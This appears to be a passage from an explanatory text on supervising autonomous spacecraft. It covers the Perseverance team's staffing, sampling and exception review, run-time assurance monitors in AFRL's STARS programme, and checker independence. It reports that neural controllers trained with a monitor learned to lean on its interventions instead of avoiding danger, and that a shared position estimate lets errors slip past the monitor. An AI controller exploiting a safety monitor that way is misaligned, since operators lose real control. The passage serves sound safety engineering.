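A mission can't quickly replace trained operators. Training takes 2 to 12 months at half time, and takes longest for the rover planners who design the drives. Trainees learn by shadowing real shifts, so a large class has to share the available places. They also can't practise sampling while the rover spends weeks driving. The team coped partly because former operators could return from other JPL projects, a reserve that a small company with one fleet would not have.

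The layoffs also came two days after the team had stopped driving to investigate a brake problem. Some of the rover's brakes were closing while the motors were still turning too fast, which could damage both. The mission allowed each motor five such events in its lifetime, and one steering motor had already had three. The mechanisms group had lost a quarter of its core staff, but the others increased their hours on Perseverance, in some cases fourfold. They found new settings, and the rover was driving again two weeks after it had stopped. A team can't rely on such an impressive effort every time.

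JPL has since had further layoffs, and automation can relieve some of the pressure on the remaining staff. After damage grounded the helicopter Ingenuity in January 2024, engineers programmed it to record its condition and take pictures every day. The rover now collects basic information from it every week without an operator. This is safe because a grounded helicopter can do little harm. When a spacecraft can still move, cutting its operations staff because the software works well also removes the people who would take over when the software fails.

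### What automated rule checks miss

Software can check every plan against the flight rules for a fleet of any size, and fatigue doesn't affect its checks. This gives reviewers more time for the questions that need judgement. Perseverance's team has been moving toward this approach since landing.

Checking a setting against a rule doesn't show whether the rule is right. Perseverance's motor software originally waited 110 milliseconds for a brake to close before releasing control of the motor. Tests on a copy of the rover on Earth showed that the brakes could take longer than the limit set for the earlier rover Curiosity, partly because Perseverance's brakes work in pairs. A program that compared the setting with the specified 110 milliseconds would have found no error.

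Engineers discovered the problem while studying detailed data from another fault on sol 1108. A steering motor had turned about 100 degrees after its brake should have closed. They found similar movements in six earlier drives and later raised the waiting time to 250 milliseconds. A new rule can now prevent that error, but people had to discover it first.

### Review by sampling or exception

A team that can't review every decision can check a random sample. The 5,000 satellites in the earlier example make 20,000 decisions a day, and three people could review 200 of them, or 1%. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, a day's sample has an 18% chance of including a bad one, and a week's samples have a 75% chance. In that week, the fleet would make about 140 bad decisions.

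Sampling is therefore useful for measuring common errors and correcting the software, but it won't stop a rare mistake that destroys a satellite. Reviewers also need to recognise bad decisions. If they miss half of the ones they check, the chance of finding one within a week falls to about 50%.

Review by exception directs attention to decisions that software has flagged as unusual or dangerous. If it flags 1% of them, the workload is the same, but the reviewers should see more of the serious cases. Reviewers don't check the decisions that the software classifies as normal. Perseverance's six earlier drives show how a fault can go unnoticed in the data until something else prompts engineers to look.

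The two methods work better together. Reviewers can examine all the flagged decisions, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the flagging software misses. For actions that can't be undone, such as lowering a satellite's orbit to destroy it, a team could still require approval every time. There should be few enough of these for people to review them properly.

### Run-time assurance and STARS

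Run-time assurance places a monitor between a controller and the equipment it commands. The controller may be a neural network that is too complex for engineers to verify fully. The monitor is simpler, and engineers verify it separately. It lets safe commands through and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

Suppose a satellite must stay at least 100 metres from another one that it is inspecting. Engineers define a safety margin, *h*, as the distance minus 100 metres, so *h* must never fall below zero. One type of monitor predicts where a command will take the satellite and switches to a verified backup controller if the path would break the limit. Another type makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies this condition:

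*rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0*

*α* is zero at the limit and grows with the margin, so the satellite has to slow down as it gets closer. If *α(h)* is 0.01*h* per second, the satellite may approach at up to 2 metres a second from 300 metres away and 0.5 from 150 metres, but it may not come closer than 100 metres. If the network outputs a speed of 3 metres a second at 300 metres, the monitor reduces it to 2. The example assumes the satellite can change speed instantly, but a real monitor must allow for braking.

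The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed this approach in a three-year programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that steer satellites around another spacecraft to inspect it. The monitor enforces 14 limits at once, including those on collisions, temperature, battery charge and pointing sensors at the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a rudimentary form of run-time assurance, but their monitor is designed to keep the satellite working instead of stopping everything.

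The operator is on the loop and can use a prototype interface to choose between trained networks, set the limits, rank those limits by importance and turn some of them off. If the satellite still behaves badly, the operator can override the network with scripted commands. The interface also has a mock-up of a timeline that would show when and why the monitor intervened.

The team tested the system in simulation and on laboratory drones that imitated the motion of satellites. On processors suitable for some space missions, the networks and most versions of the monitor took less than two milliseconds to run, which is fast enough for real-time control. These results are promising for the software, but they don't show whether operators would set the limits well. The team has left a study with experienced spacecraft operators for later.

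Networks that were trained with the monitor running, and not penalized when it intervened, learned to rely on its interventions instead of avoiding danger, which resembles complacency in people. Penalizing each intervention during training can discourage this. Operators should also treat frequent interventions as a warning about the controller, even if the satellite has stayed within every limit.

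Run-time assurance seems the best safeguard for fast decisions with clear physical limits, because it works without waiting for anyone on Earth. But a satellite can stay within all 14 limits while inspecting the wrong spacecraft or doing nothing useful all day. People can also misconfigure the limits. An operator who turns one off for a special manoeuvre and forgets to restore it creates a latent error like those on Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi.

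### AI that helps reviewers

An AI assistant could read every plan, compare it with past ones and point out what looks wrong. That would save time and might catch problems that no rule covers, but the danger is that the assistant would also decide which parts of a plan people look at.

Cummings and Mitchell saw this with a much simpler aid. One version of their software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Each suggestion was reasonable for the conflict it addressed, but following it sometimes created another. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that already needed help. In the busier session, their drones spent as long in queues as those of participants who had only a table of text.

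The assistant's design affects which errors get through. Reviewers may accept a bad plan because the assistant recommends approval or, if it only lists objections, because they take an empty list as approval. As with AI-written rover routes, comparing some of the assistant's verdicts with those reviewers reached on their own would show whether people still find problems that it misses.

### When is a checker independent?

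If two checks each miss 10% of bad plans and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If half of each check's misses come from errors in a model they share, together they miss just over 5%. The second check then catches just under half of the bad plans that the first one misses, instead of 90%.

To predict what Perseverance's onboard planner will do, the ground team needs software that works the same way and has the same weaknesses. But agreement between the two is poor evidence that the planner's assumptions are right. On sol 1250, part of the rover's arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the ground models or any earlier experience on Mars had suggested. A second simulation with the same heating model would have repeated the error. The onboard software handled the delay because it measured the temperature and waited.

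The STARS monitor operates independently of the neural network's reasoning, so it can stop a bad command without an explanation of why the network produced it. But if both use the same estimate of the satellite's position, a 50-metre error in that estimate affects both. The monitor would need its own distance sensor, or a margin large enough to cover the error. Separate programming teams or a second AI model that received the same data would not solve this.

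A checker can catch some of a planner's errors and still share others. Before relying on a checker, a team should identify any single mistake that would make both wrong, then look for evidence that the mistake would not affect. On sol 521, a force sensor on Perseverance's arm registered a load of 93 newtons, normally a sign that the arm had hit something. Fault protection stopped the arm, but a visual check showed that it was touching nothing. The sensor had drifted since its calibration three years earlier and was 15 degrees colder than the calibration covered. Additional programs relying on that sensor would have produced the same false result.
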